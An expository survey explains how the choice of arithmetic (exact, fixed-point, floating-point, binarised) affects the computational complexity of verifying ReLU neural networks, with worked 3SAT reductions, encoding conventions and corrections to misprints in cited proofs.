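# Does the choice of arithmetic change how hard it is to verify a neural network?

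## What is being decided, and in which arithmetic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets from data. Some networks recognise road signs for cars or help doctors diagnose patients, and a wrong output there can injure someone. Verifying a network means either proving that no input in a stated range leads to an output the designers have ruled out, or finding one that does. Testing is weaker because it runs the network on only a sample of inputs.

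Most verification methods have treated a neural network's weights as ordinary numbers and its arithmetic as exact. But a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit. The rounded network is a different function from the exact one, so a property can hold for one and fail for the other. Complexity theorists have also asked whether the arithmetic changes how much work it takes to determine if a property holds.

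### Networks and queries

A feedforward network is a stack of layers in which the output of one layer is the input to the next. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a vector of constants b (the biases) and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), and each entry of the result is the value of one neuron. Most of the complexity results concern the ReLU activation, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

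One of Bollig's examples is a network that computes the larger of its two inputs and is small enough to run by hand. It has three hidden neurons, relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂) and relu(−x₂), and its output is the first hidden value plus the second minus the third. On the input (3, 2), the hidden values are 1, 2 and 0, so the output is 3. On (2, 3), they are 0, 3 and 0, and the output is also 3. The record of which neurons are on is called the activation pattern. For (3, 2), the first two neurons are on and the third is off. As long as the pattern stays the same, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so its slope can change only where a neuron switches on or off.

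A verification query consists of a network, an input condition and an output condition. The answer is "yes" if some input that meets the input condition gives an output that meets the output condition. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, use this form, also known as reachability. The output condition usually describes the forbidden outputs, so "yes" means a violation exists and "no" means the network is safe. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, start from the requirement that every allowed input gives an acceptable output, then negate it to get the same search for a violation.

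Local robustness is the standard example. A classifier labels an image correctly, and we ask whether any image close to it receives a different label. The classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. If "close" means that no pixel changes by more than ε, the allowed inputs form a box around the image, described by two inequalities per pixel. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that robustness certification is therefore a verification query whose output condition is the region of wrong decisions. With ten classes, that region has up to nine parts ("output 3 is at least as large as output 7", and so on), so nine queries with one inequality each cover it.

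Henzinger and colleagues ran such queries on a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and whole-number pixel values. At ε = 1 each pixel can take up to three values, so there are up to about 10^374 images around a single test image, too many to check one by one.

Other properties can be put in the same form with a little more work. Fairness, in Bollig's formulation, requires the same decision for two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. A query can express this by treating two copies of the network, side by side, as one larger network.

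### Two languages for the conditions

A linear specification is a conjunction of linear inequalities, for example "x₁ is between 0 and 1, and x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 3". The set of points that satisfy it is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Robustness boxes are linear specifications, as are most of the conditions that verification tools handle in practice.

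A bit-vector specification treats each input and output as a string of binary digits. It can apply AND, OR and NOT to these strings digit by digit, test the results for equality, and combine the tests with "and" and "not". For example, it can express the condition "the last digit of y is 0" by requiring the bitwise AND of y and 00000001 to equal 00000000. Every second representable number satisfies this condition. No linear specification can pick out that set, because linear specifications define convex sets, and a convex set that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1.

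Bit-vector specifications can express any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, even though the bitwise language has no addition. Henzinger and colleagues move the addition into the network. They add an output neuron that computes the weighted sum in the inequality and shifts away everything except its sign bit, so the specification only has to check that this bit is 0. The language can also express a good deal more, and Henzinger and colleagues concede that it is strictly more expressive than the linear conditions most often seen in practice.

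### Three ways to store a number

Exact arithmetic works with rational numbers of any length and never rounds the results of a computation. The description of the network stores each weight as a numerator and a denominator in binary, so 1/3 takes three binary digits and a sign.

Fixed-point arithmetic allows a set number of digits before and after the binary point. In the notation of Alsmann and colleagues, a format with b bits in total and f fractional bits contains the evenly spaced numbers n/2^f, for whole numbers n from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. With b = 8 and f = 4, these are the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. The total b is the bit-width, which is unrelated to layer width, the number of neurons in a layer.

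If a result falls between two representable numbers, a rounding mode selects one of them, such as the nearest or the lower. If it lies outside the representable range, an overflow mode applies. Saturation replaces the result with the closest end of the range, while wrap-around drops the surplus leading digits. In the 8-bit format above, 7.5 + 1 gives 7.9375 with saturation and −7.5 with wrap-around. Some analyses ignore overflow. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020), for instance, neglects saturation on the ground that wide enough temporary registers could avoid it.

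The timing of the rounding also matters. Alsmann and colleagues round after every operation. Henzinger and colleagues add up all the products that enter a neuron, round the total once (their formula rounds down), and then clamp it between zero and a maximum, which applies both ReLU and saturation in one step. Suppose three products of 1/8 each enter a neuron in a format with two fractional bits, and values are rounded down. Rounding each product before adding gives 0, while rounding the total of 3/8 gives 1/4. Two devices with the same number format and weights can therefore compute different functions.

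Floating-point arithmetic stores a sign, a significand (the leading digits) and an exponent that places the binary point. Alsmann and colleagues write the representable numbers as ±(1 + k/2^p) · 2^E, where p is the number of stored significand bits and the range of the exponent E depends on how many bits store it. In the common 32-bit format, float32, p is 23 and E runs from −126 to 127. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the numbers. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001. Above 16,777,216 it is 2, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 in the usual rounding mode gives 16,777,216 again. Adding another 1 still changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218, so the order of additions can change the result.

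Read literally, that definition excludes zero, because the factor 1 + k/2^p is never below 1. ReLU neurons often output zero, so any working version of the definition has to include it. The IEEE 754 standard, which most hardware follows, reserves certain exponent codes for zero, extremely small numbers and infinity, the usual result of an overflow.

### One network, several answers

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron h = relu(x/3) and one output y = relu(3h). The input condition is x = 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 1. The query is therefore whether x = 1 can give an output above 1. In exact arithmetic, h = 1/3 and y = 1, so the property holds. But a binary format can't represent 1/3 exactly, so it stores a nearby value instead. The outcome below assumes that the weight is rounded to the nearest representable value and that the format has enough integer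 bits for the weight 3.

| Arithmetic | Stored in place of 1/3 | y | "y is at most 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1/3 | 1 | holds |
| Fixed-point, 2 fractional bits | 1/4 | 3/4 | holds |
| Fixed-point, 3 fractional bits | 3/8 | 9/8 | fails |
| Fixed-point, 4 fractional bits | 5/16 | 15/16 | holds |
| Fixed-point, 5 fractional bits | 11/32 | 33/32 | fails |
| Floating-point, float32 | 11,184,811/2^25 | 1 | holds |

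This alternation continues at every precision, because with f fractional bits, y is 1 − 1/2^f when f is even and 1 + 1/2^f when f is odd. More precision makes the violation smaller, but there is no number of bits beyond which the property always holds. In float32 the stored weight is slightly too large, as it is with 3 or 5 fractional bits, and the exact product is 1 + 1/2^25. That excess is less than half the gap between 1 and the next float32 number, so the last rounding removes it and the property happens to hold.

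Calling a network "6-bit" does not specify which function it computes, because the rounding rule, the number of integer bits and the handling of overflow also matter. If weights always round down, y never exceeds 1 and the property holds at every precision. If the format with 3 fractional bits has only one integer bit besides the sign, the weight 3 overflows. Saturation turns it into 15/8, which gives y = 3/4, and wrap-around turns it into −1, which gives y = 0. In both cases the property, which failed before, now holds.

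The example is artificial, since the property sits exactly on the edge of being true. Henzinger and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) that built a network with the same behaviour and also found such discrepancies in networks from practice. A query is incomplete unless it specifies the arithmetic, and the field's common query language recently changed to reflect that. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note that networks typically run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while verification tools often treat them as functions on the real numbers. Their version of the language requires users to declare a number type in each query, such as float32 or int16. Users may also declare the type "real", which explicitly permits the tool to ignore rounding.

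A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on its hardware. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and proofs about real numbers do sometimes fail on deployed networks.

### What the complexity classes measure

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the question, measured in bits. Growth is polynomial if the time or memory needed is at most some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much faster, since each additional bit can double the work.

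A problem belongs to NP if every yes-answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" both mean polynomial. For a quantised network, one whose weights are already in a finite format, the natural witness is the offending input. In the check that Alsmann and colleagues describe, a computer confirms that the input meets the input condition, runs the network on it, and tests whether the output meets the output condition. Finding the witness may be much harder than checking it. A no-answer, which is the one that certifies safety, need not have a short proof.

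A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NP-complete problems are thus the hardest in NP. Verification with exact arithmetic and linear specifications is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers ("for every a there is a b such that for every c…") is true, which resembles working out whether a player can force a win in a game. In NEXPTIME, witnesses can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NP lies within PSPACE, and PSPACE within NEXPTIME. NP and NEXPTIME are provably different. Whether NP and PSPACE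 differ is an open question, although few experts expect them to be equal.

Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, even with unlimited time. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification can be undecidable. They take a ReLU network with layers of at most four neurons, feed its output back in as its next input, and ask whether the sequence ever enters a given region. This question is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, and NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete when there is a limit, depending on how the limit is written.

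None of these classes predicts how long a given tool will take on a given network. A class describes the worst instances of each size, and robustness queries about a trained classifier may not resemble them. Two methods for the same problem can also have very different running times. Henzinger and colleagues kept the same solver, 6-bit digit classifier and queries but changed how they translated each query into logic, which left the complexity of the problem unchanged. Among runs that finished, the median time fell by a factor of about 560, and at the largest attack radius the share of queries solved rose from 1% to 56%.

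### Three choices that fix the problem

"Verifying a finite-precision network" can refer to several problems, which differ in their arithmetic, their specification language, and how they encode the bit-width. Even the choice of encoding can change a problem's complexity class.

A description of a quantised network lists every bit of each weight in its final format, so the description is at least as long as the bit-width. Complexity theorists call this encoding the bit-width in unary. Each number in an input uses no more bits than a weight does, so an input can serve as a short witness.

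A dynamically quantised network is given as rational weights and a number format to run it in, with the format's bit-width written in binary. A bit-width of 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 21 binary digits to write, but storing one number in that format takes 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes. Appending a zero to the binary bit-width doubles the storage. An offending input can therefore be exponentially longer than the question about it, so the guess-and-check argument for NP no longer works as it stands.

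Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere drew attention to this effect in 2012, outside the study of neural networks, in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*. They wrote a 138-byte file containing a formula to check whether the order of addition matters for two bit-vectors of a million bits each. A standard tool expanded it into a 103-megabyte circuit. For the full bit-vector logic in their paper, which includes arithmetic and shifts, satisfiability is NP-complete when widths are written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when they are written in binary. The network specifications use a weaker, bitwise language, whose satisfiability problem stays in NP even with binary widths.

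Alsmann and colleagues justify both conventions by how networks are used in practice. Engineers usually train a network in a high-precision format and quantise it afterwards for a particular device, so it may come with a recommended bit-width given as an ordinary number. On a device where the network is already installed, the width corresponds to the size of physical registers, so writing it out is the more realistic measure.

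Their classification distinguishes five verification problems. It pairs exact networks only with linear specifications, because bit-vector specifications need numbers with a fixed number of digits, which rationals don't have. It pairs both quantised and dynamically quantised networks with either linear or bit-vector specifications, and in both cases the finite format may be fixed-point or floating-point.

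The two ways of recording the bit-width hardly differ at everyday widths. Writing the number 32 in binary takes six digits, and storing a 32-bit number takes 32 bits. The binary convention matters for how difficulty grows as precision increases without limit, so a hardness result that depends on it does not carry over directly to an 8-bit network on a phone.

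## How hard is verification with exact arithmetic?

Exact arithmetic is the simplest case to analyse because it has no bit-width, rounding mode or overflow rule. For ReLU networks with rational weights and linear specifications, deciding a verification query is NP-complete.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues claimed both parts in the appendix to *Reluplex* (2017), their paper on a verification tool of that name. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found a gap in the proof of each part, and they gave the first full proof. They extended that proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

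### Guessing which neurons are on

Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the witness, as one can for a quantised network. With exact arithmetic, this puts the problem in NP only if some offending input is short enough to write down. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a short input always exists. Other kinds of network might have no short offending input. For example, if neurons could square their inputs, a query could require x² = 2, which no rational number satisfies. Thirty layers of squaring would also turn 2 into a number with more than a billion binary digits.

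Sälzer and Lange avoided the difficulty by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input. The check then has four steps, which Alsmann and colleagues summarise as follows:

1. Guess an activation pattern, with one bit per neuron (1 for on, 0 for off).
2. Replace the ReLU in each "on" neuron with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the ReLU in each "off" neuron with the constant 0. The network now computes a linear function plus a constant.
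3. Combine this network with the input and output conditions in one system of linear inequalities. Add an inequality for each neuron so that any solution fits the guessed pattern: the sum that enters an "on" neuron must be at least 0, and the sum that enters an "off" neuron must be at most 0.
4. Find out whether the system has a solution.

Such a system is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A sum of exactly 0 fits both settings of a neuron, but this doesn't matter because both give the output 0.

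Bollig's network for the larger of two inputs, with hidden neurons relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂) and relu(−x₂), is again a useful example. Suppose the question is whether the output can reach 5/2 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 3. Under the pattern on, on, off, the output equals x₁, which is at most 2, so this linear program has no solution. Under the pattern off, on, off, the output equals x₂, and x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 is a solution, which proves the answer is "yes" because one successful pattern is enough.

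To prove the answer "no", a verifier has to rule out every pattern, and n ReLU neurons have 2^n of them. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and therefore about 2 × 10^90 patterns. The tool split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for neurons where it had to, and a single contradiction often eliminated many patterns at once. One property set an upper limit on the score for the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved this property for 41 networks, averaging about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on four others.

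The activation-pattern proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons. With ten ReLU neurons, there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve, however many identity neurons the network has. With no ReLU neurons, a single linear program is enough. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time whenever the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concludes more broadly that the activation function determines the complexity of questions about inputs, while the arithmetic determines the complexity of questions about changes to the weights.

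The 2022 version of the proof covers every piecewise linear activation function. The witness records which linear piece applies at each neuron. Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, so the proof does not cover them.

Many tools express the same search as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the neuron is on. Sälzer and Lange point out that this translation needs a known bound on the sum that enters each neuron. In general, such bounds exist only if the input condition limits every input, so the translation does not by itself give a shorter proof that the verification problem is in NP.

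### Why the input also works as a witness

Katz and colleagues had chosen a valid witness. The missing argument is a standard result. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program.

Any solvable linear program has a solution at which enough of the inequalities hold as equalities to fix every coordinate, apart from variables that can be 0. These coordinates solve a square system of linear equations, so Cramer's rule gives each one as a ratio of two determinants of the coefficients. If the coefficients are short numbers, the determinants are not very long. With 100 variables and whole-number coefficients of size at most 256, a determinant is a sum of 100! products of 100 coefficients each, so it is smaller than 2^1325. The numerator and denominator of each coordinate therefore have at most 1,325 binary digits.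 Doubling the number of variables slightly more than doubles that length.

If the answer to a query is "yes", the linear program for the offending input's activation pattern has a solution. It therefore also has a short solution, whose input coordinates form a short offending input. Sälzer and Lange state this as a corollary of their membership proof and note that an extended version of the Reluplex paper still lacks the argument.

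Strict conditions such as y > 1 need one more step, because the point where the inequalities hold as equalities may violate them. One can replace the condition with y ≥ 1 + t, maximize t up to some limit such as 1, and check that the maximum is positive. Maximizing t is again a linear program, so the short-solution result still applies.

### Turning a formula into a network

The standard way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Both proofs start from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause has three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

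Consider the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C). The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small subnetworks called gadgets imitate the parts of the formula:

- **Literal:** the gadget for A outputs a, and the gadget for "not A" outputs 1 − a.
- **Clause:** the gadget adds up its three literals to get s and outputs 1 − relu(1 − s). This is 0 if s = 0 and 1 if s is at least 1.
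- **Conjunction:** the gadget adds up the clause outputs to get y. The output condition requires y to equal the number of clauses, which here is 2.

| A, B, C | A or B or C | not A or not B or C | y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | s = 1, output 1 | s = 1, output 1 | 2 | true |
| true, true, false | s = 2, output 1 | s = 0, output 0 | 1 | false |
| false, false, false | s = 0, output 0 | s = 2, output 1 | 1 | false |
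| true, true, true | s = 3, output 1 | s = 1, output 1 | 2 | true |

The ReLU in the clause gadget stops a clause from counting more than once. If y were the sum of all the literals, the assignment (true, true, false) would give 2 + 0 = 2 and pass, even though it violates a clause.

Some neurons in this network use the identity function. Sälzer and Lange replace each with two ReLU neurons, because v = relu(v) − relu(−v), so the hardness also holds for networks that use only ReLU. Alsmann and colleagues use slightly different gadgets that also end in a ReLU. Their clause gadget is relu(relu(s) − relu(s − 1)), and their conjunction gadget subtracts n − 1 from the sum of n clause outputs and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if every clause output is 1.

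### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

So far the translation assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but the network accepts any real number. If every input is 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, every clause has s = 3/2 and outputs 1, and the output condition holds. This happens for every 3SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. The input condition cannot exclude this point without also excluding some 0/1 assignments, because linear specifications define convex sets and 1/2 lies between 0 and 1. The network therefore needs another gadget for each input, whose output distinguishes 0 and 1 from other values.

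Katz and colleagues used the gadget relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε), for a very small number ε, and required its result to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange noticed that the result lies in that range for every input between 0 and 1, so the gadget excludes none of them. Setting every input to 1/2 therefore meets all the conditions of the original translation, so the answer is "yes" for every formula. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in their extended version. Raising the lower limit from 0 to ε/2 is enough, because then only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1 pass.

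Sälzer and Lange's own gadget is relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2) − 1/2, and its output has to be 0. The two ReLUs sum to the distance between x and 1/2, so the output is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. This holds for every real x, so the translation needs no input condition.

Alsmann and colleagues restate the proof with a different formula, relu(relu(1/2 − x) + relu(1/2 − x) − 1/2). They describe it as 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, but as printed it is 1/2 at x = 0 and 0 from x = 1/4 onwards. The repeated term looks like a misprint for relu(x − 1/2). With only that change, the expression inside the outer ReLU would be Sälzer and Lange's gadget, which is never positive between 0 and 1, so the outer ReLU would make it 0 throughout that interval. The signs also have to be reversed, giving 1/2 − relu(1/2 − x) − relu(x − 1/2), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. An outer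 ReLU leaves this expression unchanged on that interval.

| Gadget | x = 0 | x = 1/4 | x = 1/2 | x = 3/4 | x = 1 | Inputs from 0 to 1 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, ε = 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | all |
| Sälzer and Lange | 0 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Alsmann and colleagues, as printed | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 to 1 |
| The same with the repeated term changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |
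| The same with the signs changed too | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 and 1 |

The misprint does not affect the theorem, because the 2021 proof has a correct gadget. With that gadget, the query for the example requires y = 2 and a gadget output of 0 for each of a, b and c. The answer is "yes" exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The network's size grows in proportion to the formula's, so a polynomial-time verifier would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

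### Does the hardness survive on simpler networks?

Sälzer and Lange show that several natural restrictions on networks do not make verification easy. One might hope such restrictions would help, because a network built from a logical formula looks nothing like a trained classifier.

Depth is one of them. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they restrict the inputs to between 0 and 1 and let the network compute

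y = Σᵢ [relu(1/2 − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ relu(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j. The output condition is y = n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum is 0 only if every clause has s of at least 1. In the example with three variables, the assignment true, false, false gives y = 3/2, as required. The assignment true, true, false gives 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, and setting every input to 1/2 gives 0. The whole network needs 2n + m ReLU neurons, which is eight here.

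The construction also leaves a margin. If no assignment satisfies the formula, and no clause repeats a variable, then y is at most n/2 − 1 for every allowed input. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives a point that violates some clause, which subtracts 1 from y. Moving back to the original input can reduce this penalty, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much. Small changes to the weights therefore cannot turn a "no" into a "yes" if the output condition is y ≥ n/2 − 1/2. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) rejects the related hope that hard instances depend on finely tuned weights.

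The shape of the input region makes little difference either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for one hidden layer and one output whenever the input region contains an open set, meaning that it extends at least slightly in every direction around some point. Sälzer and Lange's construction, with the margin just described, already proves hardness with one output for boxes, although the 2024 paper describes the one-output case as previously unresolved.

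Verification stays NP-hard even if each ReLU neuron has only one input with a non-zero weight, provided that the network may also contain identity neurons. The proof replaces the clause gadgets with an output condition that requires s ≥ 1 for each clause, leaving only the ReLUs that force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Without identity neurons, two such inputs per neuron are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues prove that it also stays NP-hard when layers are limited to four neurons.

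Verification is easier when the network has few inputs. In a single hidden layer with two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. The lines for 100 neurons divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so only about 5,000 of the 2^100 activation patterns can occur, and a verifier can try them all. With d inputs and n neurons, the number of regions grows roughly like n^d, which is polynomial in n for fixed d. But image classifiers have hundreds of inputs or more, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible in its dependence on d. The paper recommends heuristics, or training methods and special architectures that guarantee efficient verification.

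More expressive specifications can leave the complexity unchanged. One ACAS Xu property allows the angle to the other aircraft to lie between 0.7 and 3.14 radians or between −3.14 and −0.7, which no single conjunction of linear inequalities can express. Sälzer and Lange observe that the witness can include which alternative holds, so queries that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" remain in NP.

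The restriction on weights is the most relevant to number formats. For any positive rational numbers c and d, verification is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d and each inequality in the specification involves only one variable. With c = d = 1, the gadget that restricts the inputs becomes 1 − relu(−x) − relu(x), which is 0 exactly when x is −1 (false) or 1 (true). The clause gadget printed in the 2022 paper has a sign error, so with c = d = 1 it gives −1 instead of 1 when exactly one literal is true. The corresponding formula in the 2021 proof gives the right value. Sälzer and Lange also sketch a proof for networks whose weights and biases are all −c or c, with inequalities that may combine several variables.

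A weight of −1, 0 or 1 fits in two bits. Storing the weights at low precision therefore does not make verification easy when the inputs and the values inside the network remain exact.

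## Does a finite number of bits make verification easier?

Finite precision does not make verification easier in the worst case, even though a verifier could in principle try every input. A format with b bits represents at most 2^b numbers, so a quantised network has finitely many inputs. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is NP-complete, as it is in exact arithmetic, for both linear and bit-vector specifications.

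In exact arithmetic, the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons, but with a finite number of bits, even a network without ReLUs can be hard to verify.

### The input as a witness

Membership in NP is simpler to prove with a finite number of bits than in exact arithmetic, because a counterexample is always short enough to serve as the witness. To check it, a computer only has to run the network and test the two conditions.

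The run reproduces whatever the format does, including rounding and overflow, so the same proof works for fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. The proof also covers activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which the activation-pattern proof does not, as long as a computer can compute their rounded values in polynomial time. Alsmann and colleagues still cite the theorem that solvable linear programs have short solutions, but their result for quantised networks doesn't need it.

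Bit-vector specifications add only one step, evaluating a bitwise formula on two given strings of digits. That takes time proportional to the bit-width times the length of the formula, so the problem stays in NP. It is also NP-hard because satisfiability of the bitwise language is already NP-complete, so a query can be hard even if the network just copies its input. The PSPACE-hardness result for bit-vector specifications concerns dynamically quantised networks, whose numbers can be exponentially longer than their description.

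The argument assumes that the network's input has a fixed size. Graph neural networks accept graphs with any number of nodes, and each node updates its values from those of its neighbours. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, show that verifying these networks under linear constraints is PSPACE-complete, even though every number has a fixed width. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states the result for bit-widths written in unary, so the hardness does not come from long numbers. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some yes-answers about graph networks have no short witness.

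### How many bits does the hardness need?

Henzinger and colleagues had already remarked that the translation from 3SAT also works for quantised networks. Alsmann and colleagues explain that this is because, apart from the conjunction gadget, the translation uses only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1 and their negatives, which almost any format represents exactly. The conjunction gadget adds up the outputs of n clauses, so the format has to hold totals up to n. They ask for log₂ n integer bits, rounded up, which is one too few when n is a power of 2. For example, three integer bits besides the sign can only hold values below 8, so n = 8 needs a fourth.

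This version of the proof doesn't rule out a fast method for all 8-bit networks, because the number of bits it needs grows with the formula. A small change to the network fixes this. The network can combine the clause outputs in pairs, rather than adding them all at once, with neurons that compute relu(x + y − 1). When x and y are 0 or 1, such a neuron outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Further layers combine the results in the same way, and the last neuron outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

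With 1,000 clauses, the original gadget produces totals up to 1,000, which require 10 integer bits and a sign bit. The tree needs 999 neurons in 10 layers, and no sum in it exceeds 2. The largest number in the network is then 3, reached when all three literals of a clause are true.

A 4-bit fixed-point format with one fractional bit contains the multiples of 1/2 from −4 to 3.5. It can represent every weight and intermediate value in this network exactly, so no rounding or overflow occurs, and the rounding and overflow modes don't affect the result. Verification is therefore NP-hard even when restricted to 4-bit networks. The same network also fits into any larger fixed-point format with a sign bit, at least two integer bits and at least one fractional bit, including the 8-bit format with four fractional bits described earlier.

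With whole numbers only, three bits are enough. The translation also becomes simpler, because the input condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 allows only the values 0 and 1. It no longer needs the gadget that forces inputs to take those values, which was the delicate part of the proof in exact arithmetic.

In floating-point arithmetic, that gadget also accepts some inputs that are very close to 0 but not equal to it. For example, if x = 2^−30 in float32, the gadget's 1/2 − x rounds to 1/2, so it accepts x as if it were 0. The reduction still works because such an input acts as false in the rest of the network. The literal "not A" is 1 − x, which rounds to 1, and three literals of size 2^−30 add up to far less than the 1 that a true clause needs.

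### Networks with one-bit weights

Binarised networks are the extreme case of low precision. Their inputs, weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or +1, and a neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying them is NP-complete. The hardness proof needs only a single layer.

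It uses one neuron per clause, with +1 for true and −1 for false. In a formula with six variables, the neuron for the clause (x₃ or not x₅ or x₆) computes

−x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − x₇ − 1,

where x₇ is an additional input that should equal +1. If all three literals are false, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. A single true literal lowers the sum to −1, and further true literals lower it more, so the output is −1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input with x₇ = +1 makes every neuron output −1. The proof needs x₇ because the neuron has to subtract 2, and with one-bit weights it can only do that by subtracting 1 twice.

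The condition as printed mistakenly requires that if x₇ = +1, then every neuron outputs −1. Any input with x₇ = −1 meets this, so the answer to the query would be "yes" for every formula. Replacing "if … then" with "and" repairs the proof and makes the condition a linear specification.

In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) reach the same conclusion for a network with a single output. Their clause gadget outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, and their conjunction gadget subtracts m − 1 from the sum of m clause outputs. The constants 2 and m − 1 do not fit in one bit, so strictly speaking these networks are not binarised. The tree construction solves this problem too. The sign of x + y − 1 is +1 only if both x and y are +1, and the sign of x + y + 1 is −1 only if both are −1. Layers of these two gates can evaluate any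 3SAT formula using only weights and biases of −1 and +1, so verification is NP-hard with one-bit weights and one output.

Goyal and Dutta also prove NP-completeness for a form of robustness in which an attacker covers a rectangle of an image and chooses the value of each covered pixel separately. In their construction, the rectangle covers the whole image. Each pixel can take 256 values, but the first layer turns it into −1 or +1 by comparing it with 127.5, so the rest of the network receives only one bit per pixel.

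### Linear networks lose their easy method

Finite precision has so far left the complexity class unchanged, but it does change the class for linear networks, in which every neuron uses the identity function. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that, in exact arithmetic, every verification problem studied in earlier work can be solved in polynomial time for these networks.

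Consider a linear network with three inputs and the output

y = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃.

The query is whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce y = 11. In exact arithmetic they can, for example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3/7, and a linear-programming solver finds such a point quickly. Suppose instead that the network uses 5-bit whole numbers, from −16 to 15. Each input then has to be 0 or 1, and the possible outputs are 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The answer is now "no", only because fractional inputs such as x₃ = 3/7 are no longer allowed. No rounding or overflow occurs anywhere in the network.

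Adding one fractional bit changes the answer back to "yes", because the inputs 1/2, 1/2 and 1 give 1.5 + 2.5 + 7 = 11. But adding fractional bits does not make the general problem easy, because with f of them, the input condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2^f allows only 0 and 1/2^f, which stand in for 0 and 1. In the example, the target becomes 11/2^f, and the answer is "no" again.

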